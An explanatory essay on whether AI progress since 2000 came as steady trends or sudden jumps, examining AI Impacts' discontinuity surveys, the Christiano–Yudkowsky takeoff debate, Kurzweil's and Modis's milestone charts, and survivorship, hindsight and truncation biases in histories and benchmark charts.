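# Steady trends or sudden jumps: AI progress since 2000 and the biases in how its history is told

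## What counts as a steady trend and what counts as a jump

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth over time in what computer systems can do, from playing board games and labelling photographs to writing text and code. People who study it disagree about whether progress since 2000 has been regular enough to extrapolate or has consisted of ordinary years interrupted by sudden advances. They disagree partly because most people know about past AI through histories, whose writers choose which events to include.

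The history of computer chess can be told as a sudden jump or as a steady trend. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York. About five hundred people filled a studio for each of the six games, and the Internet Chess Club (2025) still describes the match as a historic turning point. By then the Swedish Chess Computer Association had for years been playing chess programs against one another on standard hardware and publishing their ratings. The year 1997 does not stand out on its list. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, took the best program on the list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no advance as large as ten years of earlier progress.

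Both accounts are true. Deep Blue ran on special-purpose chess chips, while the Swedish list covers programs on standard hardware. A match against the champion also measures progress differently. Newspapers report whether the machine wins, and a machine that improves a little every year will still go from losing to winning on one particular day. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, after losing the first game. Fifteen months later, the machine's share of the points had risen from a third to a little under three-fifths, which was enough to turn a loss into a win.

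### The terms

A milestone is a single dated achievement that a history lists as a mark of progress. Many histories list the 1997 match, for example. A frontier series is the best result anyone has reached on one measure by each date, so only a new record adds a point. The trend is the line or curve that best describes a frontier series up to a given date.

Here are three invented frontier series. All of them gain two points a year for the first three years.

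| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Change of pace | 10 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 29 |

A jump, which many writers call a discontinuity, is a single result far above what the earlier trend implied for its date, such as 25 in year 4 when the trend implied 16. Growth then returns to the old two points a year. A change of pace is a lasting change in the slope, with or without a jump. In the bottom row, the slope rises from two points a year to five. The last two rows both end at 29, but if these trends continued, the series with the jump would reach 37 by year 10 and the series with the new pace would reach 49. In year 4, nobody could have known whether the 19 in the bottom row was a small jump or a change of pace, and only the results from years 5 and 6 rule out a small jump.

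AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of 38 technological trends that includes the chess study, measures how far above the trend a result is by how many years early it arrived. It counts only jumps of more than ten years, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. The invented result of 25 came only four and a half years early, so it would not count. The verdict on chess also depends on this cut-off, because the Swedish list contains a four-year jump in 2008.

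A real series can jump and start growing faster at the same time. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record about nineteen years ahead of trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year, and from then on it rose by 129 each year.

Most frontier series in AI come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare systems. It reaches saturation when the top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one system from another. The line then goes flat even if the systems keep improving.

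Skill at games can be measured by Elo rating, a scale with no fixed maximum that is calculated from the results of games between rated players. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses this scale. A given rating difference implies the same expected score whether the players are beginners or masters. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points higher can expect to win about 76 percent of the available game points, and one rated 400 higher about 91 percent. By that formula, the two Deep Blue matches imply that the machine gained roughly 180 rating points on Kasparov from the first match to the second, though six games per match are far too few for a precise estimate.

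### Steady in what sense

The top row of the table shows linear growth, the simplest kind of steady trend, with the same amount added each year. Exponential growth, such as a series that runs 10, 20, 40, 80, is also steady because it doubles every year, but someone who expected a straight line would report a string of jumps. In the loosest sense, a history is steady if someone could have predicted it, whatever the shape of the curve.

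Whether a series contains a jump can depend on which trend it is measured against. AI Impacts looked at the largest warships of the Royal Navy between 1637 and 1876. Against a linear or exponential trend, their tonnage had eleven jumps, each equal to between 10 and 100 years of progress along the trend, and their weight in the water had six. Against a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate rises as the ships get bigger, neither measure had any. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the warships' exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of their hyperbolic one.

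There is some reason to doubt that hyperbola, because a flexible enough curve can fit almost any jump. It matters a good deal whether anyone would have drawn it beforehand. But the ambiguity isn't limited to ships. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to world economic output over the last 10,000 years. One hyperbolic curve fits the whole period, but the industrial revolution was still sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay classifies such histories as "continuous, but fast".

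The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of curve in deciding whether a development looks like a jump, so honest histories of the same technology can differ. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives when measured by energy released per unit of weight. They were not clearly an advance when measured by cost, although the evidence on cost is weak.

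### Whether the past gives warning

AI Impacts says it did the survey to learn whether AI will progress abruptly on the way to human-level ability, and so which research and precautions are worth the effort now. If very capable systems arrive after years of slightly less capable ones, there is time to find faults in the weaker versions and for governments to react. But tests on last year's system offer much less protection if a single result can bring a decade of progress at once.

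Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known defender of the continuous view. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, traces that view to the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano revisited and extended Hanson's arguments in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

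He called this a slow takeoff, a name that has misled people because the growth is fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, compared with a normal rate of 3 percent. Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is still very steep. The label "continuous" is not much better. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that the word hides what each camp believes, since continuous change in this sense can still be very rapid if slightly less rapid change came first.

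Christiano explained the reasons for his forecast most clearly in September 2021, in a long written debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that AI models become more useful "in a pretty smooth way" with each increase in size or year of research. He said big jumps happen mostly where few people are working. Once an industry spends heavily on a problem, he argued, its teams have already made the easy improvements, and no single idea can add much to the best system. A week later, when Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI forecasting, joined the discussion, he gave his historical argument. He expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, trains or solar panels, and treated the atomic bomb as the most extreme plausible case. He also thought that extending a trend had worked better than other kinds of forecasting. He was not certain of any of this, and elsewhere put the chance of a fast takeoff, with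 no four-year doubling first, at about 30 percent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this picture confuses smooth causes with smooth effects. In a nuclear reactor, one of his examples, the reaction dies away if each split atom leads on average to 0.999 further splits, but keeps growing at 1.001. He says there was an almost critical pile before the first critical one, but only an hour before. He makes the same argument about chimpanzees, which he estimates have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery of humans but nowhere near 10 percent of their effect on the world. So a forerunner can have most of the technology without much of the impact, and people can infer little from the existence of forerunners about how much warning they will get.

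For AI his main exhibit is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from the company DeepMind, which beat the European champion 5–0 and then Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo contained little that was new as technology, Yudkowsky argues, and yet it "broke trends on Go performance". (Deep Blue did not impress him in the same way. In 2016 he listed it among the events that were no sign that advanced AI was near.)

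Yudkowsky and Christiano give surprisingly similar estimates of the size of the jump. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Christiano, judging a later and stronger version, first estimated five or six years, measuring skill in "stones", a unit taken from Go handicaps. Yudkowsky objected that somebody could have searched for a unit that made past progress look steady. Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo points and reached a best guess of about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

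Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what causes jumps. Christiano attributes a jump like AlphaGo to a large laboratory entering a field where one programmer could hold the record, which implies that such jumps should become rarer as spending rises. Yudkowsky expects important advances to keep breaking trends, because a new system can cross a threshold that its predecessors did not reach. Later results can provide evidence on at least this part of the dispute if someone tracks spending.

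Other parts are harder to test. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until an AI powerful enough to bypass the ordinary economy appears, so decades of smooth economic growth would not count against his view. Christiano found this exasperating, and said that anyone who wants credit for events that surprised others has to say in advance what they expect. Yudkowsky replied by warning of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was once its outcome is known. People can now describe AlphaGo as normal progress, he said, but he did not remember the field announcing a year earlier that it would soon challenge professional players. The warning is fair, but it applies less to Christiano than Yudkowsky supposed, because Christiano's Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

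### Why more milestones do not settle it

Both men argue largely from examples, and either could add more. Yudkowsky suspects that people who like smooth graphs seek out industries that have them. Christiano replied that the cases of continuous change were not handpicked, and asked for examples of sudden impact other than nuclear weapons. The AI Impacts survey instead counted jumps across 38 series, and found at least one large jump that clearly broke from the earlier trend in 12 of them, about a third. But its researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they warn that their figure is at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

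Another view is that a list of milestones, however long, can't show whether progress was steady or came in a jump. Suppose a score of 15 in the invented table is human level, and a historian records when a system first reached it. The historian would write "year 4" for all three rows. That date is correct, but it doesn't show whether the system barely passed 15 or far exceeded it, or how fast later systems improved. For that, the historian needs the scores before and after, including those from uneventful years that nobody wrote about.

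Milestones also record what outsiders saw, and when. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a short note on Issawiki, asks whether there was any jump inside DeepMind, how many designs the company tried before AlphaGo, and how good the second-best was. If DeepMind discarded a long run of steadily improving versions, its engineers saw steady progress while everyone else saw a jump on the day of the announcement. A public list of achievements cannot show whether there was also a jump inside the lab.

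The work starts with how each history chose its milestones and what a fuller record would add. The next step is to choose a scale and measure any jump in years of earlier progress. The third is to account for computing power, money and effort, because a jump that took a large increase in these inputs means something different from one that took little. Only then is it worth testing whether the overall pace has changed and judging whether the newest models break the trend.

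## Checking how a history chose its milestones

A list of milestones is a small sample of everything that happened, so a reader needs to know four things about how it was made: who chose the entries, when they chose them and how much they already knew about what came next, what rule they used to include an event, and which events they could have known about. Few lists provide all four answers, so a reader usually has to infer some of them from the entries.

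### Three lists since 2000

Three very different histories can serve as examples. The first is an online timeline of AI that volunteers write and anyone can edit. The second is a popular article, *Between the Booms*, a *Communications of the ACM* column by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh about AI's unfashionable years. The third is the set of milestone charts at the start of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that change is accelerating towards a "singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life.

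| | Volunteers' timeline | Haigh's column | Kurzweil's charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Many editors, at different times | One historian, in 2024 | Kurzweil, from lists Theodore Modis had collected by 2003 |
| Entries since 2000 | 102 | Include robot vacuum cleaners, Siri and Watson | None in the combined list; the last is from 1995 |
| Empty years | 2001, 2003, 2021 | Not a year-by-year list | Every year after 1995 |
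| Who announced them | Google or its subsidiaries feature in 12 of 29 entries for the 2010s | Mostly the companies that built them | Nobody in particular; most entries are clusters of events |
| Failures | None in 2000–2019 | Yes, such as artificial life | No failed AI projects |

The volunteers' timeline has 6 entries for 2000–2004, then 10, 10 and 19 for the next three five-year periods, and 32 for 2020–2024. The kind of entry also changes. Sixteen of the 32 are from 2023, and ten of those are lawsuits, open letters, government meetings and similar events, including two suits by the same picture agency. Those ten record public argument about AI rather than improvements in it, so the fivefold rise in entries doesn't show that AI progress became five times as fast.

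The gaps are no more reliable. The timeline has no entries for 2021, when Google announced the conversational language model LaMDA, GitHub previewed its programming assistant Copilot and DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody seems to check the dates closely either. In early October 2026, the timeline included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, with a date that was still in the future, 20 November 2026.

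None of the 45 entries for 2000–2019 is about a system that failed to do what its builders wanted. The entry on DARPA, the American defence research agency, is typical. It mentions that the agency offered prize money for self-driving vehicles in 2004 but leaves out that no vehicle finished the course that year. Later entries include complaints and security incidents, but still no abandoned projects.

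Three events appear in both the timeline and Haigh's column: iRobot's vacuum cleaners, Apple's voice assistant Siri, and Watson, the IBM system that beat two human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The first two are consumer products, and the third was a television appearance. Both compilers may have heard of an event through the same publicity, so its appearance on two lists isn't necessarily independent evidence of its importance.

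### Where Kurzweil's milestones came from

Modis, a physicist and forecaster, was well placed to check Kurzweil's charts. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) traced all the data for the graphs in the book's first chapter to two of his own articles. Kurzweil had presented the data as coming from fifteen independent sources, but Modis counted fourteen sets of milestones. One consisted of his own guesses, and another had reached him without dates, so he had filled them in himself. The other twelve sets had heavily influenced both. Some of those twelve were weak, such as a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil's fifteenth set was the average of thirteen others.

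The pool also covered history unevenly. Only Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" gave dates for the whole period from the big bang to the internet. Most of the other sets came from specialists who covered the part they knew. A period that interests many specialists will get more milestones, regardless of what happened in it.

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, describes how he had boiled his sources down to 28 "canonical" milestones, most of them clusters of events. To turn dates into a measure of change, he assumes that all of these are equally important and calculates

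ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the complexity that a milestone adds, I is its importance (the same for all) and ΔT is the number of years until the next one. Milestones that lie closer together therefore mean faster change by definition.

Suppose something equally important happened every ten years from 1910 to 2000. A compiler who remembers every event since 1970 but only every third one before that would list 1910, 1940, 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. The gaps shrink from thirty years to ten, so the formula shows the pace of change tripling even though it was constant. The calculation can't distinguish faster change from better memory of recent events.

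Modis objects to the exponential curve, not to the method. He fits an S-curve to the same milestones, which implies that change is about to slow down. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he pointed out that the exponential would require more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. A decade later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that the exponential had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. His own curve put the next one at about 2033.

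That would be a good test if somebody else had judged it. Modis himself decided whether 2008 or 2015 contained a milestone, and an enthusiast for smartphones or deep learning could have decided otherwise. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then added AI itself as a milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years before his curve had predicted one. That paper has a written rule that an event counts as "major" if the dataset mentions it at least twice. But the pool of events is weak, because ChatGPT supplied 25 of the milestones, which Modis checked and edited, and four scientists who suggested additions had seen his list first. Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's S-curve both rest on the spacing of events that somebody remembered to record, so they are poor evidence that progress is either speeding up or slowing down.

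### How events drop out of the pool

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by only the members that succeeded. Histories of technology have this bias when the writer starts with what works today and traces its origins. They then record the successes that led to the present and leave out rival projects that looked just as promising at the time.

Which earlier work a history treats as a milestone depends heavily on when the history was written. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, underlie nearly all of today's prominent AI systems. For *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, Haigh looked through the major textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s and found neural networks missing. One leading textbook never mentioned them, and another, from 1983, dismissed them in two sentences. A history based on those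 books would have left out the approach that later prevailed. In 1996, a philosopher's textbook treated artificial life, which simulates evolving populations of programs, as one of three main approaches to AI, but it later faded. The volunteers' timeline has an entry for a 1997 neural-network design that later did very well, but none for Tierra, the program that had made artificial life exciting.

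Success can also remove an achievement from the pool of candidate milestones. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh notes that people stopped regarding chess and route planning as signs of intelligence once computers did them easily. Someone compiling a history by looking for "AI" may then miss decades of gradual improvement and include only the results that still seemed astonishing.

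Developers choose which results to show, so the record is already selective before historians use it. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis, answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Its dialogue with Winograd so impressed readers that textbooks reprinted extracts for decades. Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even on blocks.

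If a program has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt and its developer records twenty attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A film of that success is genuine, but it doesn't show the other nineteen attempts. This matters most for a milestone list when the developer's demonstration is the only evidence for an entry.

Journalists then choose among the showcases, favouring contests and records. In 2018 a system from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 on a reading test on which people had scored 82.304. The lead of 0.136 points was too small to show much about ability, but it let journalists write the headline that a machine had outscored humans, and the volunteers' timeline includes the result.

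Press reports can also supply milestones that never happened. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, and quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists reasons to distrust the article. Minsky denied the quotation, one of Shakey's developers complained that the reporter had described scenes he never saw, and the article gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. People still cite the forecast as an example of early hype.

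### Hindsight

The biases above affect which events a list includes, while hindsight affects how likely those events seem to have been. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in experiments he published in 1975. In one, he gave people a short account of the obscure 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. Each of those groups rated the outcome it had heard as more likely than the uninformed group did, even when Fischhoff told people to answer as if they didn't know the result.

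He and Ruth Beyth also tested memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they had students estimate the chances of various events on the trips. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher figures than they really had to events they believed had happened. So asking experts afterward whether they saw an advance coming is a weak check.

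Muehlhauser read a 1965 attack on AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and thought its criticisms were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But he couldn't tell whether he would have found it convincing in 1965, because he already knew how the next fifty years had gone. Similarly, someone who knows that neural networks succeeded can find plenty of early papers that seem to predict it, and can then describe the result as steady progress that everyone should have expected.

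### Did AI really have winters?

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the first AI "winter", commonly dated to 1974–1980, did not happen. The usual history of AI alternates booms with winters, periods when enthusiasm and money dried up, and commonly dates the second winter to 1987–1993. If that history is right, progress in AI has repeatedly stopped and started.

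He looked for records that covered more than the famous laboratories. One was the membership count of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, when the AI winter was supposedly at its deepest. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s.

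Haigh attributes the mistake to who tells the story. Cuts in American military funding fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Online summaries then presented their experience as the history of the whole field. But the insiders did not fully agree. Muehlhauser found that one of them, Nils Nilsson, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

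Membership and word counts measure interest in AI, which could grow even if programs didn't improve. Haigh's figures undermine the claim that the field collapsed in the 1970s, but they don't show that its results improved steadily.

He does accept the later winter, which came after companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. But much of the relevant work went under other labels, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. By 1984 IBM researchers had built a reliable speech recogniser by training statistical models on huge amounts of text, and they didn't call it AI. During the slump that approach reached home computers as dictation software, and neural networks from Bell Labs went into commercial machines for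 reading cheques.

A list that picks its milestones from work called AI will have few from the 2000s and many from after the name came back into fashion in the 2010s, so part of the apparent jump between the two periods comes from a change of label.

### Tasks that nobody has solved yet

A history that includes every success, famous or not, can still get the pace of progress wrong if its dataset is truncated, meaning that it leaves out every case that hasn't yet reached its end. In AI, these are usually tasks still unsolved when someone draws the graph.

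Suppose researchers set 100 new tasks every year. In every year's set, two tasks take one year to solve, two take two years, and so on up to 50 years. In 2020 a historian collects every solved task and works out how long each took.

| | Tasks set in 2000 | Tasks set in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by 2020 | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Average time, solved tasks only | 10.5 years | 3 years |
| Solved within five years | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

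The second row shows tasks being solved three and a half times as fast as they used to be because it leaves out the slower tasks from 2015. A task from that year could get into the 2020 data only if it was solved within five years, while many tasks from 2000 that took longer had time to get in. The bottom row gives both sets of tasks the same five years, and the acceleration disappears.

Comparing at equal ages wastes whatever happened to the older tasks after year five. Survival analysis, a set of methods familiar from medical trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, uses all of it. An unsolved task from 2015 stays in the count as "more than five years so far". The standard calculation goes through the tasks' lives one year at a time and asks what fraction of those still unsolved fell during that year:

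S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here S(t) is the share still unsolved after t years, n is the number of tasks unsolved at the start of each year and d is the number solved during it. When the two sets of tasks are combined, 4 out of 200 are solved in their first year, 4 out of the remaining 196 in their second, and so on, which leaves 90 percent unsolved after five years. The calculation then drops the tasks from 2015, because nobody has seen their sixth year yet. Of the 90 tasks from 2000 that are still unsolved, two are solved in year six, so the share falls to 90 × 88/90, or 88 percent. By year twenty it is 60 percent. If the historian runs the calculation separately for 2000 and 2015, the two curves are identical for the first five years.

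In 2020, fewer than half of the tasks had been solved, so nobody could have worked out the median from these data, let alone the true average of 25.5 years. The method also assumes that tasks leave the count for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, but researchers sometimes stop testing systems on a benchmark because it seems hopeless. If the historian treats such a benchmark as unobserved from then on, the remaining benchmarks are easier than average and the curve falls too quickly.

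### The chart of benchmarks overtaking humans

The best-known chart of accelerating AI progress may have this fault. Douwe Kiela and colleagues published it in 2021 in a paper on Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that people keep making harder. Each line follows the best score on one benchmark until it passes human performance, and newer benchmarks have steeper lines. The paper put the time to reach human level at about 18 years for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six years for the photograph collection ImageNet, and about one year for GLUE, a group of language tests from 2018.

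Kiela and others updated the chart in 2023 for the company Contextual AI, and explained the scale. They set the best score in the paper that introduced a benchmark at −1 and the human score at 0, and rescale every later result X as

(X − human) / |start − human|

If people score 90 and the first system scored 60, a later score of 81 becomes (81 − 90)/30, or −0.3.

The example of the 100 tasks applies to the original chart, which showed only benchmarks on which systems had caught up with people. By 2021, a benchmark from 1998 had existed long enough to produce a long, gentle slope. One from 2018 had existed for three years, so if systems had reached human level on it at all, its line had to be steep. Any 2018 benchmarks that would take fifteen years to reach that level couldn't have been on the chart.

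The 2023 version is better in this respect because it includes BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks on which models were then still some way short of people. But the post says this is the only such benchmark on the new plot, and later mentions that Dynabench's own datasets "remain far from solved". The compilers chose from "well-known" benchmarks for language models, and apparently didn't count their own unsolved datasets among them.

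Some evidence that benchmarks are being beaten faster remains even after accounting for truncation, which leaves slow benchmarks out of the recent part of the chart but doesn't remove fast ones from the older part. In the invented example, two tasks out of every hundred are beaten in their first year, whether they date from 2000 or 2015. If nothing had changed in AI, the older part of the chart should have its share of benchmarks beaten within a year, but it has none. GLUE was beaten within a year, and Contextual AI reports that SuperGLUE, its intended longer-lasting replacement, was beaten even faster.

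The chart is good evidence that systems mastered some prominent language tests unusually fast around 2018–2020. That is a weaker claim than people usually take from it, because it can't show how fast systems were mastering benchmarks in general. Some old benchmarks may have been solved within a year and then forgotten, since MNIST is famous partly because it lasted. The people who write benchmarks also influence how quickly they are solved. After SuperGLUE, researchers deliberately wrote much harder tests and began giving models few or no worked examples, and the lines for the new tests were slightly less steep. To measure the general trend, somebody would have to take every benchmark published in, say, 2010 and 2018 and compare the share from each year that systems mastered within three years.

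### Forecasts written beforehand

A record of what people expected at the time helps correct for hindsight. Adding more cases doesn't, because the compiler still knows how things turned out. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed one such record, a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and these looked no different from earlier ones that had already failed.

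The database is also truncated, so its failed predictions don't establish that AI is always twenty years away or that the forecasters knew nothing, though they may well have known little. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed is a failure, and those predictions are disproportionately the ones that expected short waits. A 1970 forecast that gave the year 2050 can't yet count for or against its author.

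The pool of forecasts is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of the collection and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts belonged to some of the same circles. Muehlhauser suspected that a search among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different views.

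Muehlhauser also went back to the original texts to check whether early predictions were as optimistic as people remember. Some were, such as the mathematician I. J. Good's 1962 guess that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. Herbert Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" is one of the most quoted lines. But Simon goes on to say in the same passage that people would keep the advantage in many jobs, and Muehlhauser thought it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI.

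The best evidence of what researchers expected is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. The survey was taken after some of the early confidence had worn off, so it doesn't prove that researchers were cautious in 1960. Still, the common belief that the whole profession promised thinking machines within a generation comes largely from a few people who wrote their hopes down. Muehlhauser points out that sceptics may have had less reason to publish a date.

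Christiano and Yudkowsky's dispute over smooth and sudden progress relies heavily on past examples, but they also made one forecast that avoids these problems. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which they would give different odds, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave about 8 percent. Christiano gave only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests held in that period, and he fixed a rule in advance for deciding which problem was hardest.

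At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, enough for gold, within the normal time limit. The contest's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI relied on former medallists. Both systems solved five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule.

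Yudkowsky therefore did better on the medal, though neither man had called it likely. He had given it at least twice the probability Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. That is a modest shift from a single question, but nobody can dispute what either man expected. The comparison doesn't settle whether the gold medal was a jump. The best score rose from 28 to 35 in a year, but the forecasts included only the odds of reaching gold, so there are no expected yearly scores to compare that rise with.

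## Building a record that includes what histories leave out

A record that can correct the popular histories must include the dull results as well as the famous ones. It also needs rules for what to collect, because people who set out to collect everything tend to collect whatever is easiest to find.

### Assembling the data

Whoever compiles the record first defines which tasks it covers. "Every speech-recognition test that researchers released between 2000 and 2010" is a better definition than "AI progress" because a critic can point to a missing test, while nobody could say when a list of "AI progress" was complete. The definition also limits the conclusions, since a record of benchmarks can't show progress on tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

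Next, the compiler writes down the rule for inclusion before looking at any results. The rule should depend only on facts settled before anyone knew how systems would perform on a test, such as the test's year and place of publication. A rule that includes only "influential tests" fails this standard, since a test often becomes influential because a system did something remarkable on it. Even a modest requirement, such as results from three research groups, excludes the tests that everyone ignored.

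The next step is to add unsolved and abandoned tasks to the record, each with the date of its last known result. Survival analysis can use the data on an unsolved task up to that date. Abandoned tasks need their own label, because a test that nobody has run since 2015 doesn't show how a 2026 system would do on it.

The fourth step is to date each result, but one result can have several dates. R-CNN, a program for finding objects in photographs, appeared as a preprint in November 2013 and at a conference in June 2014. Mixing preprint and conference dates creates false gaps and bursts in a steady series of results. The earliest public date is usually the best choice, as long as the compiler uses it for every entry.

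The compiler also records the training data, the computing power, and how many attempts the developers made. For example, by 2017 systems had solved the version of the reading test bAbI that gave them 10,000 training examples of each kind of question, but not the version that gave them only 1,000. A single "solved" date for bAbI would be wrong about one of the two versions.

Finally, a second person codes a sample of the entries without seeing the first person's answers. Suppose two people label 100 benchmarks as solved or unsolved and agree on 90. If each of them labels 80 as unsolved, they would be expected to agree on 68 by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

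κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.69 is respectable. The ten disputed cases are still worth discussing because disagreements often show where the written rule is ambiguous.

### What the existing collections let in

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, tried something close to this in 2017 with its AI Progress Measurement project. At the launch, EFF said it wanted to cover even problems so hard that nobody had a good benchmark for them. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) lists problems separately from the tests of them, so a problem can have an entry without any scores. One entry, marked unsolved, is to build a single system that can solve every solved problem in the document.

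But Eckersley and Nasser merged eight earlier collections, including the Swedish chess ratings, and so inherited their compilers' choices. The merging was also incomplete, as their notebook lists 34 results on finding objects in photographs that the import program skipped. On one set of photographs, the best skipped score rises from 35.4 in 2010 to 43.7 in 2012. In 2014, R-CNN scored 58.5 and a later program scored 59.2, and both results were skipped too. These two come from a division of the contest that allowed extra training data, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier scores. Even so, a chart without them would have missed one of the early successes of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The project stopped in 2017.

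The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, has lasted much longer. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. It tracks selected benchmarks and compares many of them with human performance, so it is useful for a quick view of the present. It is a poor basis for measuring how common jumps are, because its editors choose tests that interest people that year. Stanford HAI also warns in the chapter on technical performance that AI is advancing faster than many of the methods for evaluating it.

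Papers with Code came closer to covering the whole field. The website linked research papers to their software and ranked the results on each benchmark until Meta closed it in July 2025. One of its creators gave a figure of 1,500 leaderboards, which Coursera repeats, while Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) counts 9,327. Codesota presents itself as the site's successor, so it has some reason to emphasize how much was lost, but the smaller figure may just be older.

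Much of the data survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which has five datasets, including about 576,000 paper records and 2,250 rows of evaluation tables. The archive is a static copy, so a trend line that goes flat after mid-2025 means only that nobody is adding results.

In May 2026 Niels, an employee of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, launched a new site under the old name. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reported about 3,000 results after the first week. Niels began with the models in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library. That is a sensible way to build a useful website quickly, but it starts from models that people still want to run, so using the site to study the 2010s would reintroduce survivorship bias.

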